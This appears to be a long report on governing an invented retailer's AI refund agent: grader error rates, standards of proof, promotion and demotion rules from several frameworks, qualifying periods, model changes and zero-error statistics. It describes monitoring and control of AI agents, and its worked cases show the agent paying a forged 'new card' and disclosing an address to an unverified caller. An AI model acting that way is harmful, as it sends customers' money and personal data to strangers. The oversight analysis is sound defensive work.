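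Human reviewers agree closely when the rule is clear. The two annotators in the flight-booking study disagreed on only one of 208 cases (kappa 0.985), although both had helped write the paper and knew the rules well. Two people who searched 80 of the food-ordering conversations for any defect reached a kappa of 0.61. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, of which 8 were flagged by both. Most of the differences were real defects that one of them had missed. The retailer should therefore give reviewers specific entries to check, and still expect them to miss some errors.

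The retailer should also test a grader before using it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required a kappa of at least 0.70 and a false-positive rate of at most 15% on two sets of 30 human-labelled cases. Only two candidate models passed. The false-positive rate here is the share of the grader's alarms that people rejected, which depends heavily on how common violations are in the test.

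### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

The exact rules in the table were right in 98% of their alarms mainly because 274 of the 327 runs contained a violation. In live use, critical errors should be far rarer. Suppose the refund agent makes 4 in 3,600 refunds, and the retailer has a grader that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 3% of clean refunds. Over 90 days it would raise

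- 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 true alarms, and
- 0.03 × 3,596 = 107.9 false ones.

Only 3.8 of about 112 alarms (3.4%) would be real. With the confidentiality grader's error rates from the table, fewer than 1 in 100 of about 435 alarms would be real.

The grader would still be useful for choosing which refunds to check, though it would be a mistake to treat its alarms as confirmed errors. A clerk who spent three minutes on each of the 112 alarms could check them all in under six hours, and would probably find most of the critical errors. Reading all 3,600 refunds at the same pace would take 180 hours.

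For half of its flags to be correct, the grader could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of clean refunds. An AI grader is unlikely to be that accurate on questions of judgement, but a program that compares the account paid with the account on the order might be. The retailer should therefore use exact checks like this one wherever an entry allows them.

### Two standards of proof

The retailer has to decide on the first day whether to restrict the agent, usually with little evidence, but it can wait for the logs before it confirms an error.

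Reasonable suspicion is enough to restrict an agent, because a restriction is temporary and costs little. A week of full review takes a clerk about 11 extra hours, or $280 at $25 an hour. If a real fault sent one in ten refunds to a stranger, at $200 each, a week without the restriction would cost $5,600. On these figures, restricting the agent is worth the cost whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5%.

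A failed exact check, or an employee or customer report that matches the list, will usually meet that standard, but an alarm from the AI grader, at 3.4%, does not. If every alarm restricted the agent, the agent would face a new restriction more than once a day and never work at its normal level. A clerk should first open the case, then enter a provisional record if the log or the payment supports the alarm.

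An error should be confirmed only if it more likely than not occurred and evidence for all five facts comes from sources the agent can't edit. Zhang and colleagues provide the closest data on how many suspected errors are confirmed at this step. In one batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected issues. After a second check that attempted to refute each one, 85 (58%) were confirmed, 22 were explicitly rejected and 40 were left unsettled. The reviewers were people who had read the conversations, so the share confirmed might be lower for customer complaints.

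One argument for a much lower standard is that a false confirmation could cost the retailer far less than promoting an agent with a real fault. A false confirmation could cost another 90 days of random sampling, which is 36 hours of a clerk's time or $900, plus whatever the higher limit would have saved. If a promoted agent sent one refund in 100 to a stranger, at $300 each, the retailer would lose $10,800 over the next 90 days and would no longer be taking the random sample that might have caught the fault.

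An undecided record blocks promotion, which already gives the retailer most of the protection it needs. Confirming errors on weak evidence would add little safety, send developers looking for faults that don't exist, and make a clean period nearly impossible for any agent that attracts complaints. A standard as strict as "beyond reasonable doubt" would also be wrong, because it would clear agents that had probably made a grave error.

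The retailer needs a separate rule for missing evidence. Hua and colleagues propose that a provider should lose the case if it can't produce a matching log within three days. The retailer needn't be that strict, since a log can disappear for innocent reasons. But it should leave the record open when a log is missing, so that losing a log never helps an agent get promoted.

### A completed record

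In a later qualifying period, a customer returns a $160 jacket. On day 23, someone emails from an unfamiliar address, quotes her order number and asks for the refund to go to a "new card". The agent pays it. Four days later, the customer asks where her money is.

The agent's owner argues that the payments team is at fault because its tool accepts any card. The finance manager agrees that the tool needs repair but still confirms the error, because the money went to an account that no clerk had approved. The retailer and the record below are invented.

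| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suspected error | Entry 2, paying the wrong account |
| Boundary in force | List version 2, signed before day 1: refunds go to the payment method used for the order, unless a clerk approves another |
| Action | Day 23, 14:02. The agent called the payment tool for $160 to a card ending 9026, and the tool reported success |
| State before | Order snapshot, 14:01: customer paid with a card ending 4471; no refund yet |
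| State after | Payment processor's record: $160 reached the card ending 9026 |
| Agent version | 3.4, with the model, instructions and tools listed in the deployment log |
| Link | The tool call and the payment share a reference number; the complaint names the same order |
| Approval | The clerks' approval log has none for this payment |
| Agent's account (claim only) | "Refunded to the customer's updated card" |
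| Exclusions | None applies: the order record was correct, and the bank did not redirect the payment |
| Provisional record | Day 27, by a service clerk, on the complaint and the payment record. A clerk approves every refund from then on |
| Decision | Day 29, by the finance manager: **confirmed** |
| Contributing causes | A forged email; instructions that did not cover changed cards; a payment tool that accepts any card |
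| Repairs | The owner corrects the instructions; the payments team makes the tool refuse cards that are not on the order |
| Similar cases | A program compared every refund since day 1 with the card on its order and found no other mismatch |
| Still unknown | Who sent the email |

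## Rules for promotion, demotion and the qualifying period

A confirmed critical error blocks the refund agent's promotion. The retailer still has to decide how long the agent must wait, how much authority it loses in the meantime and what it must do to qualify again. Published frameworks differ widely on all three points, and few cover a change of model during the qualifying period.

### The published rules

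Bara measures time in work cycles, the fixed periods in which many software teams plan and review their work. An agent must spend at least three cycles in the lowest of four tiers before it can move up, five in the second and eight in the third. For each promotion it also needs a low enough error rate, no critical errors and enough reviewers for the next tier's checks. In Bara's worked example a cycle lasts two weeks, so an agent would take at least 32 weeks to rise from the bottom tier to the top. It drops one tier immediately if anyone detects a critical error, if its error rate exceeds the threshold for two cycles in a row, or if the team no longer has enough people to check it.

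Bara's appendix, a quick-start guide, doesn't define "critical error" either. Unlike his main text, it requires three consecutive cycles before any promotion and lets any team member demote an agent after a near miss. The retailer wants to move its agent from random sampling to reviewing only flagged cases. It would have to wait 16 weeks under the main text and six under the appendix.

Bara also limits how much autonomy an agent can gain from a good record. He sets a default tier from four factors: how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error could do, and how well AI has performed on that task. If an error could have legal or financial consequences, the default is never higher than the second tier, where a person reviews every output before it goes out. The refund agent can pay money and disclose addresses, so by this default it should not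 work under random sampling, even with a clean record.

IDC requires an AI system to meet six conditions at the same time:

- accuracy above the threshold on every measure that applies to the activity;
- a statistically significant number of real transactions;
- no critical override events during the measurement window;
- a complete audit trail;
- a reason and a confidence level with every output;
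- a proposal that covers only the activity the system has demonstrated.

The condition on scope would block half of the retailer's plan. The agent's record covers only refunds of up to $200, so it can't justify letting the agent pay $500. The retailer could collect the missing evidence during the qualifying period by having the agent propose a decision on every refund between $200 and $500 while clerks continue to make the payments.

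IDC's examples are looser than its conditions. For finance and contract work, its signals for reducing human review include "no material errors" and no missed material obligations. For customer service, the signal covers only how many cases the system resolves and how well it escalates the rest, so a retailer that used only this example would leave out the zero requirement. IDC also doesn't name any event that triggers a demotion, though it wants people to be able to take back control at any time.

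AWS uses different thresholds for promotion and demotion. Its "Trusted" tier starts at a score of 71, but an agent enters the tier only if it scores at least 76 throughout a window of 50 actions. It leaves when its score falls to 71. The gap prevents an agent near the line from changing tiers with every small change in score. AWS gives no figure for its separate minimum safety score. An agent also moves down immediately if the software detects an attempt to plant instructions in its input.

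AWS's safety score is capped according to how often operators reject an agent's proposed actions. If they reject 30%, the score can't exceed 70. On the same scale, one rejection in 50 would cap the score at 98, whether the rejected action was a $15 overpayment or the disclosure of an address. In AWS's adversarial tests, however, a single unauthorised tool call stops the release of a new version.

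*The Digital Apprentice* promotes an agent one skill at a time, according to how often people correct it. It divides the agent's work into windows of equal size and calculates

correction rate = outputs that needed a human correction / all outputs in the window.

The agent moves up a tier if

An agent can be promoted only if its critical error rate is lower than it was three measurement windows ago and no higher than a set limit. Enough of its outputs must also pass a quality score, where a validated one exists, and a person must authorise the promotion.

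The formula does not account for how serious an error was. Suppose each window contains 200 refunds, the limit is 2%, and clerks corrected 4% of refunds three windows ago. In the latest window they corrected two refunds, one of them because the agent had disclosed a home address. The agent's rate is 1%, so it qualifies. Another agent that needed five corrections for misspelled names has a rate of 2.5% and does not qualify. The person who authorises the promotion can still refuse it, but she would need a separate record of serious errors to know she had a reason to refuse.

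Taken literally, the requirement for improvement also holds back a flawless agent. If clerks corrected nothing in either window, both rates are zero, so the current rate is not lower than the rate three windows ago. An agent that did badly three windows ago can meet the condition more easily. This is probably an oversight, and a retailer could fix it by waiving the condition for agents already well below the limit.

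*The Digital Apprentice* also uses a rate for demotion. A skill moves down automatically if its correction rate exceeds a limit or if new requests differ too much from earlier ones. Using a rate prevents ordinary noise from repeatedly moving the agent between tiers, but it also means that a single grave error might not lead to demotion. The retailer could keep the formula and add the condition that no confirmed critical error occurred in any of the windows.

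### Which rules have field evidence

| Framework | Length of the qualifying period | Effect of one grave error on promotion | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bara | 3, 5 or 8 work cycles | **Blocks it** | None in the field |
| IDC | A window, such as 90 days, with enough transactions | **Blocks it** if a person corrected the outcome | No results reported |
| AWS | 50 actions | Lowers the score; blocks it if safety falls below the minimum | No results reported |
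| *The Digital Apprentice* | At least four windows | Counts as one correction | A pilot that did not test promotion |
| *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* | A minimum period of unstated length | Raises a failure rate | Live use, reported by its developer |

Only *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, whose author works on Microsoft's cloud network, reports live use. It reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human intervention, and that they took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, with no visible effect on customers. It reports no critical incidents.

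These results are encouraging for agents with a lot of authority, but they are weak evidence for the promotion rule. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, the promotion thresholds, the length of the evaluation period, or the number of agents promoted or demoted. The rule also doesn't require zero critical errors. So none of the frameworks in the table offers field evidence that such a requirement improves promotion decisions.

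The pilot for *The Digital Apprentice* compared ways of producing good answers, using 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. No skill moved up or down a tier during the pilot. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes testing agents before deployment on a ladder of benchmarks for each task, which would leave their operating records out of decisions about autonomy.

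### Counting days and counting tasks

A qualifying period defined in days can contain too little work. The refund agent's 90 days include 3,600 refunds only if it handles 40 a day. If requests fall to ten a day in a quiet season, the agent handles 900 refunds and the reviewer sees about 180. IDC suggests a 30-day window for a system that reconciles accounts at the financial close. Many companies close their books once a month, so that window might include only one close. IDC's separate condition on volume wouldn't help if the company counted individual entries, because hundreds of entries from one close can all have the same peculiarity.

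A qualifying period set as a number of tasks can cover too little time. A larger retailer's agent might handle 3,600 refunds in a weekend sale without encountering a month-end, a change in the returns policy or a new kind of fraud. Most complaints about those refunds would also arrive after the weekend. Bara's cycles can cover too little time, because a team can choose short ones, and can also provide too few examples, because a task that comes up once per cycle would occur only eight times before the final promotion.

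The retailer should therefore set minimums for both, such as 90 days and 3,600 refunds, and add a third minimum of 720 reviewed refunds. Without the third minimum, days and refunds would still count during a reviewer's long holiday, when few refunds were being reviewed. A qualifying period that misses any of these minimums is incomplete, but how strongly the numbers support a promotion is a statistical question.

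The retailer should also wait after the period ends before deciding. Waiting 30 days, with the agent kept at its present level, would give late reports time to arrive. The higher limit would start a month later, but that is a small delay given that promotion also ends the random sample.

### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes two properties of evidence that a simple count of clean days treats as one. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It is applicable if the conditions it depends on still hold for the agent and its surroundings. Evidence supports an agent's authority only if it is both:

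usable evidence = valid AND applicable now.

If the vendor replaces the refund agent's model on day 41, the logs from the first 40 days are still accurate, but they may not be a reliable guide to the agent's future behavior because a different model made those decisions. This is easy to forget because the agent keeps its name, login and tools.

Evidence can also stop applying when the agent has not changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. In a simulation, the market moved outside the tested conditions, and the software cut the agent's order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and stopped it from trading live. The software restored the original limit and live trading when the market calmed down. The refund agent might face a similar change during a holiday rush, or if fraudsters begin to send computer-generated photographs of damaged goods.

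*The Digital Apprentice* reports a small example of this effect from its pilot. When requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. The exact numbers mean little because an AI judge assigned them and they come from one collection of texts. Still, they show how an old record can become misleading in one respect while remaining accurate in most others.

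Most changes affect only part of the record. The table shows how the retailer might treat five of them.

| Change | What the earlier record still shows | What it no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | The payment system refuses payments above $200 | How the agent judges identity, photographs and promises |
| The owner rewrites the instructions on delivery charges | Probably most other behaviour, if tests on past cases confirm it | How the agent calculates delivery charges |
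| The retailer installs a new payment tool | How the agent decides whether to refund | Whether the money reaches the right account |
| Fraudsters start using generated photographs | How the agent checks identity | How well it recognises false claims of damage |
| The reviewer's screen gets new colours | Everything | Nothing |

The change to the instructions is the easiest to misjudge. People write instructions topic by topic, but a language model processes them all together, so a new sentence about delivery charges could change how it handles other requests. The retailer should test the new instructions on past cases from every entry in its list before assuming the rest of the record still applies.

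Shajari's software finds the affected evidence by following links between evidence and the conditions it depends on. For example, one link might connect an evaluation to a model version, and another might connect the permission to trade to that evaluation. People have to declare these links, so the software misses any they forget. It also can't react to a change it doesn't observe. If a vendor updates its model without telling anyone, the retailer will keep counting days as if the model were the same. The retailer's contract should therefore either fix the model version or require notice of every update.

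The evidence for this approach is still thin. Shajari built the software and designed the tests, which used a simulated broker. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard did not affect the agent's authority, as intended, while replacing the agent's model reduced it. The experiments did not include a gradual promotion or an agent that learns from its own work.

### Pauses and restarts

A pause stops the count but keeps the days already counted, while a restart sets the count back to zero. None of the frameworks has a full list of the events that should cause a pause or a restart, so the retailer needs to write its own list before the qualifying period begins.

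| Event | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is offline | Pause | It produces no new evidence |
| Nobody reviews the random sample | Pause | Errors that customers don't notice would go unseen |
| A clerk approves every refund during an investigation | Pause, then resume if the record is dismissed | The clerk now helps decide what the agent pays |
| A reviewer confirms a critical error | Restart once the repair is in place | The fault was present until then |
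| The vendor replaces the model | Restart, unless tests justify carrying part of the record over | The earlier decisions came from another model |

A critical error still counts if the agent makes it during a pause. Otherwise an agent that disclosed an address while the reviewer was on holiday would keep a clean record.

The qualifying period should restart when developers fix the cause of an error, not when the error occurs. If the agent makes an error on day 35 and its developers fix the cause on day 66, the fault was present for the 31 days in between. Counting from day 35 would treat those days as error-free just because nobody had found another error.

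Pauses are easy to abuse. An owner who expects trouble during a holiday sale could take the agent offline for that week and resume the count afterwards, so the record would omit the hardest week. The retailer can limit this by requiring someone other than the owner to approve pauses and by restarting the qualifying period if they exceed, say, 15 days in total.

If a vendor replaces its model every 60 days, a 90-day qualifying period that restarts with each replacement will never end. The retailer can keep the agent on the old version only until the vendor withdraws it, and the new version may well be safer.

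A better answer is to test the new model on stored cases from the old period, without paying anyone, and compare its decisions with the correct ones. If it makes no critical errors, the retailer might accept a live period of 30 days instead of 90. The live period is still necessary because a stored conversation can't show how a customer would have replied to a different message. AWS already tests an agent on cases with known answers whenever its prompt, configuration or tools change. But AWS doesn't describe resetting the agent's score after a new version passes, so the new version could start in its predecessor's tier.

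### How far a demotion reaches

A demotion under Bara's rules or *The Digital Apprentice* covers one type of task or one skill. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* normally demotes the agent for one category of incident, but if failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to giving advice. AWS scores each agent as a whole. When one AWS agent passes work to another, the action gets the lowest tier of any agent in the chain, so a demoted agent can't regain its authority by asking a more trusted one to act for it.

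None of these frameworks has a rule for whether to demote other agents on the same model when one fails. Demoting them all would be excessive after most errors, but demoting only the agent that failed would sometimes leave the same fault in others. The retailer should choose which agents to demote based on the cause of the error. The jacket refund that went to a forged "new card" had several contributing causes, and each would justify demoting a different set of agents.

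| Cause | What to demote |
|---|---|
| The refund instructions don't cover changed cards | The refund agent, for refunds only |
| The payment tool accepts any card | Every agent that uses the tool |
| The model trusts unverified claims in customers' emails | Every agent on that model that reads such emails and can pay, disclose or change something |
| Not yet known | Every agent that might share the fault and could cause the same harm |

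Sharing a model with an agent that made a critical error is not enough reason to restrict another agent. If the other agent answers questions about shoe sizes and has no access to customer data, it can't disclose an address or redirect a refund, so restricting it would take up the retailer's time without protecting anyone.

Demoting several agents at once also gives more power to anyone who wants to cause disruption. Shajari warns that an attacker could fake signs of trouble to get an agent restricted repeatedly. The retailer should still act on a credible report, but it could make any demotion of several agents expire after two working days unless the data-protection officer or finance manager renews it.

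The retailer can also remove some of an agent's powers and leave others. Shajari treats authority as a set of separate limits, such as those on actions, amounts and approvals. The trading agent that could no longer trade live could still analyse shares and propose small orders. After a disclosure, the retailer might have a clerk approve every message that contains personal data but let the agent keep paying routine refunds. This works if the fault is well understood, but full review is safer if nobody knows why the agent disclosed the address.

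A demotion should also cover actions that the agent has started but not finished. Suppose it schedules a $180 refund at 14:00, the retailer demotes it at 14:05, and the payment goes out at 15:00. Shajari solves this by numbering each version of an agent's authority and attaching the current number to every action when it is authorised. After the authority changes, the software rejects any action that carries an old number. In a test, it rejected an outdated order before the order reached the simulated broker. A real payment provider may not check such a number, so the retailer would have to hold scheduled refunds in its own system, where it can still stop them.

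### What requalification requires

Bara requires a demoted agent to complete the lower tier's cycles before it can return. *The Digital Apprentice* requires it to meet the whole formula again and get a new authorisation. AWS requires it to hold the promotion score for another full window, which the refund agent could do within a few days. When safety falls below the minimum, AWS also restores the last version that passed its tests, which is useful because reducing an agent's authority doesn't repair it.

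An agent may also need to requalify after a change that involved no error. Shajari describes three possible responses, which an organisation can combine:

- **Withdraw selected powers until new evidence exists.** A clerk approves every refund until the retailer has tested the new model.
- **Keep the powers that existing evidence still supports.** The agent continues to pay small refunds, but a clerk approves its decisions about identity.
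- **Keep all powers if existing evidence explicitly covers the change.** The retailer has already tested the new version on the same cases and has agreed in advance to accept such tests.

Withdrawing powers is the safest response, and two weeks of full review would take only about 22 extra hours of a clerk's time. The retailer could reasonably do this for every new model and use the lighter responses for minor changes.

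The choice also depends on how much risk a company accepts. Shajari gave two simulated traders the same evidence after the same market change. The cautious trader's policy cut the agent's limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the other trader's policy set a limit of $5,000 and let live trading continue. Because the same evidence can lead to different limits under different policies, the retailer should write its policy before a change happens, when nobody has a result to defend.

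After a confirmed critical error, the developers should first repair the cause and run the original case many times, because an agent can give different answers to the same input. They should also search past refunds for the same fault. The agent then needs to complete a new qualifying period without a critical error, and the person who decides on promotion needs to sign again. Shajari suggests raising limits in stages, so the retailer could raise the limit from $200 to $300 before going to $500.

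The owner might argue for a shorter period than the first, since the retailer knows the agent well and the repair was specific. This argument is convincing if the repair was outside the agent. For example, a payment tool that now refuses unknown cards doesn't change how the agent judges photographs, so most of its old record still applies. The argument is much less convincing if the developers changed the model or its instructions, because the repair may have created new faults. The full 90 days would then be appropriate. If the finance manager dismissed the error record as mistaken, the agent should return to its old level at once.

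### The refund agent over 90 days

Suppose three things happen during the invented retailer's 90-day period.

- On day 20, the agent tries to pay $450 on an order that it has not verified. The payment system refuses because of the $200 limit.
- On day 41, the vendor replaces the model.
- On day 63, a customer complains that a stranger has her address. The log shows that on day 35 the agent gave it to someone who had not passed the identity check. The conversation was not in the reviewer's random sample.

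Everything else in the record is satisfactory. The table applies IDC's conditions as written and Bara's main rule with two-week cycles. It omits Bara's default tiers, which would have ruled out the promotion from the start.

| Event | IDC | Bara |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20: near miss | Does not count, because software stopped the payment and no person corrected it | No automatic demotion, though his appendix would let any team member demote the agent |
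| Day 41: new model | No stated effect | No stated effect |
| Day 63: discovery of the error from day 35 | Does not count, because nobody could correct the disclosure | Immediate demotion to full review |
| Day 90: decision | **Promote in part**: end the random sample but keep the $200 limit | **Do not promote**: day 245 at the earliest |

Under IDC's conditions, the retailer would stop its random checks 27 days after learning that the agent had disclosed an address. IDC surely wouldn't recommend this, and the retailer could prevent it by changing the condition to "no confirmed critical error, whoever found it". IDC's condition on scope works better here, since it keeps the limit at $200.

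Bara's rule gives the right result on day 90, but the agent then can't qualify until day 245. It needs five cycles under full review, ending on day 133, and eight more under random sampling. With the three cycles in his appendix, it could qualify on day 147. Both dates are uncertain because the cycle counts are estimates. Even without the three events, the agent would not have qualified on day 90, because eight cycles take 112 days.

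If a clerk had used the option in Bara's appendix on day 20, someone would have reviewed every message from then on and might have stopped the disclosure on day 35. A demotion that covered only payments would not have affected the disclosure, though it would have seemed a sensible response to a refused payment.

Neither framework has a rule for the new model, so the retailer has to apply its own. Under its list, the near miss on day 20 is a critical error, because the promotion would have relaxed the limit that stopped the payment. If the developers correct the cause the same day, the new qualifying period ends on day 110. The change of model restarts the period again, so it ends on day 131.

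It is harder to decide how to count the error discovered on day 63. The agent's owner argues that the old model made the error, and that the retailer has already discarded that model's record. Her argument is reasonable, because if the clean days before day 41 no longer count in the agent's favour, an error from those days shouldn't automatically count against the new model. But she can't ask the retailer to count those clean days and ignore the error, and the error still matters if the new model has the same fault.

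The developers trace the disclosure to the agent's instructions, which allowed it to accept a correct order number in place of the identity check. The new model uses the same instructions, and when the developers replay the conversation in a test environment, it gives out the address again. The evidence from day 35 therefore still applies to the new model. The developers correct the instructions on day 66, and the agent no longer gives out the address when they replay the conversation. They also search every conversation since day 1 for other customers whose details the agent gave to a stranger.

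The new period runs from day 66 to day 156. If the fault had been in the old model alone, the period would have ended on day 131 as planned. The retailer then waits 30 days for late complaints, which is just long enough to catch a disclosure like this one, which came to light after 28 days. On day 186 it can decide whether to end the random sample. It can also consider the $500 limit if clerks have spent the period checking the agent's proposals for refunds above $200.

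## What a period with no recorded critical errors shows

Suppose the refund agent handles 3,600 refunds in its new 90-day period with no critical error on record. The head of customer service then has to judge how often it might make one after promotion. A clean record makes high error rates implausible, but it can't show that the rate is zero. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of refunds and on what share of any critical errors the retailer would have found.

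### The upper limit from zero errors

Assume for now that every refund carries the same chance p of a critical error, that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, and that the retailer finds every error. A single refund is then free of critical errors with probability 1 − p, and n refunds in a row are free of them with probability

(1 − p)^n.

At an error rate of one in 100, the agent would have practically no chance of getting through 3,600 refunds. At one in 10,000, it would have a 70% chance. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would have given a clean record only 5% of the time:

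(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

| Tasks without a critical error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Roughly one error in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 17 tasks |
| 500 | 0.6% | 170 tasks |
| 1,240 | 0.24% | 410 tasks |
| 3,600 | 0.08% | 1,200 tasks |

The first row matches AWS's scoring window, and the third matches IDC's sample message about invoices. Fifty actions without a critical error are very weak evidence of a low critical error rate. An agent that averages one critical error per 20 actions would still complete 50 actions without one about 8% of the time.

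The 0.08% limit means that an agent with a higher error rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the refund agent's error rate is below 0.08%, and it isn't an estimate of the agent's actual rate, which could be much lower.

IDC requires a "statistically significant" number of transactions but gives no figure. The retailer can use the same formula to calculate one, dividing 3 by the highest error rate it would tolerate. To support a claim of less than one critical error in 10,000 refunds, it would need 30,000 refunds with no critical errors, which would take 750 days at 40 a day.

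### Errors that nobody finds

The retailer doesn't find every error. If it finds and records a share d of the critical errors that occur, the chance that a refund adds one to the record is p × d, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd).

If the reviewer catches 70% of the critical errors in her random 20% sample and nobody else reports any, the detection rate is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, and the limit is 3/(3,600 × 0.14), or about 0.6%. At that error rate, the agent would have made about 21 critical errors in the 3,600 refunds. The reviewer has an 86% chance of missing each one, so she would miss all 21 about 4% of the time (0.86^21).

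In effect, the retailer has 504 fully checked refunds, not 3,600. A longer period would lower the upper limit on the error rate, but a clean record could still hide up to about 3/d errors, however long it is. After 180 clean days, the retailer still couldn't rule out 21 hidden critical errors.

The detection rate also differs between entries on the retailer's list. A program that compares every payment with the card on the order might catch 95% of payments to the wrong account, which would put the limit for that entry at about 0.09%. For disclosed addresses, the retailer depends on the reviewer and on complaints, so the limit may be near 0.6%. If nobody adds up the overpayments that share a cause, the detection rate for the fifth entry is close to zero, and a clean record is almost no evidence of how often such overpayments occur. The retailer should therefore calculate a limit for each entry,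 because a single figure for the whole list would hide the entry with the lowest detection rate.

Detecting a larger share of the errors is usually easier than waiting longer. With a detection rate of 0.14, the retailer would need about 21,400 refunds with no recorded critical errors, or 535 days, to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Suppose the retailer uses the AI grader assumed earlier, which flags 95% of critical errors and leaves under six hours of alarms to check, and a clerk recognises 90% of the critical errors it flags. The detection rate then rises to about 0.86 and the limit falls to 0.1% within the original 90 days, although real graders may do much worse.

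### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

The retailer can estimate the detection rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. The agent's record can't supply this rate, because it omits the errors that everyone missed. For example, the data-protection officer could copy 50 past refunds, put a critical error in each copy, and add the copies to the reviewer's queue over the 90 days. The copies should exist only in the review software, so that no customer receives a false message or a payment.

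If the reviewer flags 35 of the 50 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 70%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 82%. At 55%, the detection rate is 0.11, and a clean record allows about 27 hidden errors instead of 21. A cautious retailer would use the 55% figure or plant more errors.

The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. If each one shows an agent reading out a full address to a caller who has plainly failed the identity check, the reviewer will catch nearly all of them and the retailer will overestimate its detection rate. Some should be subtle, such as a refund split across two cases or an agent confirming a street name the caller guessed. Past near misses are good models. The agent's owner should not write the planted errors, because the owner wants a high score, and neither should the reviewer, who would recognise them.

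The retailer should spread the planted errors over the whole period. Bara warns that people who start out good at catching AI errors get less practice as they delegate more, and that their detection rate then "declines silently". Planting errors gives the reviewer some of that practice back. With 50 planted errors in 90 days, she sees one about every other day and probably stays more alert than she would otherwise, so the measured rate may stop being accurate if the planting stops.

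Planted errors can't reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. To look for those, the retailer could have a second person examine, without a checklist, a random sample of refunds that the reviewer passed.

### Good agents that fail and poor agents that pass

If the retailer requires zero recorded critical errors, it may hold back an agent that deserves promotion because of one chance error, or promote an agent that makes critical errors too often because none were recorded. The table gives the chance that an agent will have no recorded critical errors over 3,600 refunds, for different true error rates.

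| True rate of critical errors | Average number in 3,600 refunds | Clean record if the retailer finds every error | Clean record if it finds 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.36 | 70% | 95% |
| 1 in 3,600 | 1 | 37% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6 | 3% | 60% |
| 1 in 200 | 18 | Almost never | 8% |

With full detection, the best agent in the table fails the requirement 30% of the time. With a detection rate of 0.14, it nearly always passes, but so do most agents that are ten times worse. Poor detection makes the requirement easier for every agent to meet, and an unchecked agent would always meet it.

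Lengthening the period makes a poor agent less likely to pass but also makes a good agent more likely to fail. Testers of other systems can make both mistakes less likely by testing for longer and tolerating some failures. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA study, that a test that ends at the first failure is the shortest possible but leaves a large chance of each mistake.

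Allowing one critical error over a longer period could reduce how often the retailer rejects a reliable refund agent. Suppose the retailer finds every error and extends the period to 5,400 refunds (135 days). An agent that makes a critical error once in 1,000 refunds would still pass only 3% of the time, but an agent that makes one in 10,000 would fail 10% of the time instead of 30%.

On statistical grounds alone, allowing one error over a longer period is better than allowing none over a shorter one. The retailer may still prefer to allow none, because a single confirmed disclosure reveals a specific fault, and promoting the agent before repairing that fault would be reckless whatever the error rate. Holding back a good agent also does fairly little harm. But the retailer should expect a zero-error rule to hold back some good agents, and shouldn't conclude from one failed period that an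 agent is poor.

### Failure-free testing in aircraft, software and cars

Engineers met the same difficulty decades ago with systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose chance of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A computer that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 computers running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability by testing.

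Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that handle few inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A refund agent has some of this advantage, because the retailer can replay thousands of stored cases overnight. But Butler and Finelli add that a tester must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. At three minutes each, checking 30,000 replayed refunds by hand would take 1,500 hours.

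Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a system has run for some time without failing. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that the system survives a further time t after running cleanly for time t₀ is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An observer who knows only that the record is clean should therefore expect a 50% chance of a failure before the system has run for as long again. For the refund agent, with full detection, 3,600 clean refunds give a 50% chance that the next 3,600 will also be clean. With a detection rate of 0.14, the record counts as only 504 clean refunds, and the chance that the next 3,600 will be clean falls to 504/(504 + 3,600), or 12%.

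In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

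That distance assumes the cars never cause a death. If their fatality rate equaled the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries and crashes are far more common, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles could give acceptable evidence about them.

Kalra and Paddock also show how much the limit depends on the chosen confidence level. The car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At that level, 3,600 clean refunds would support a limit of 0.02%, a quarter of the limit that the same evidence supports at 95% confidence. Anyone who reports a limit should state the confidence level with it.

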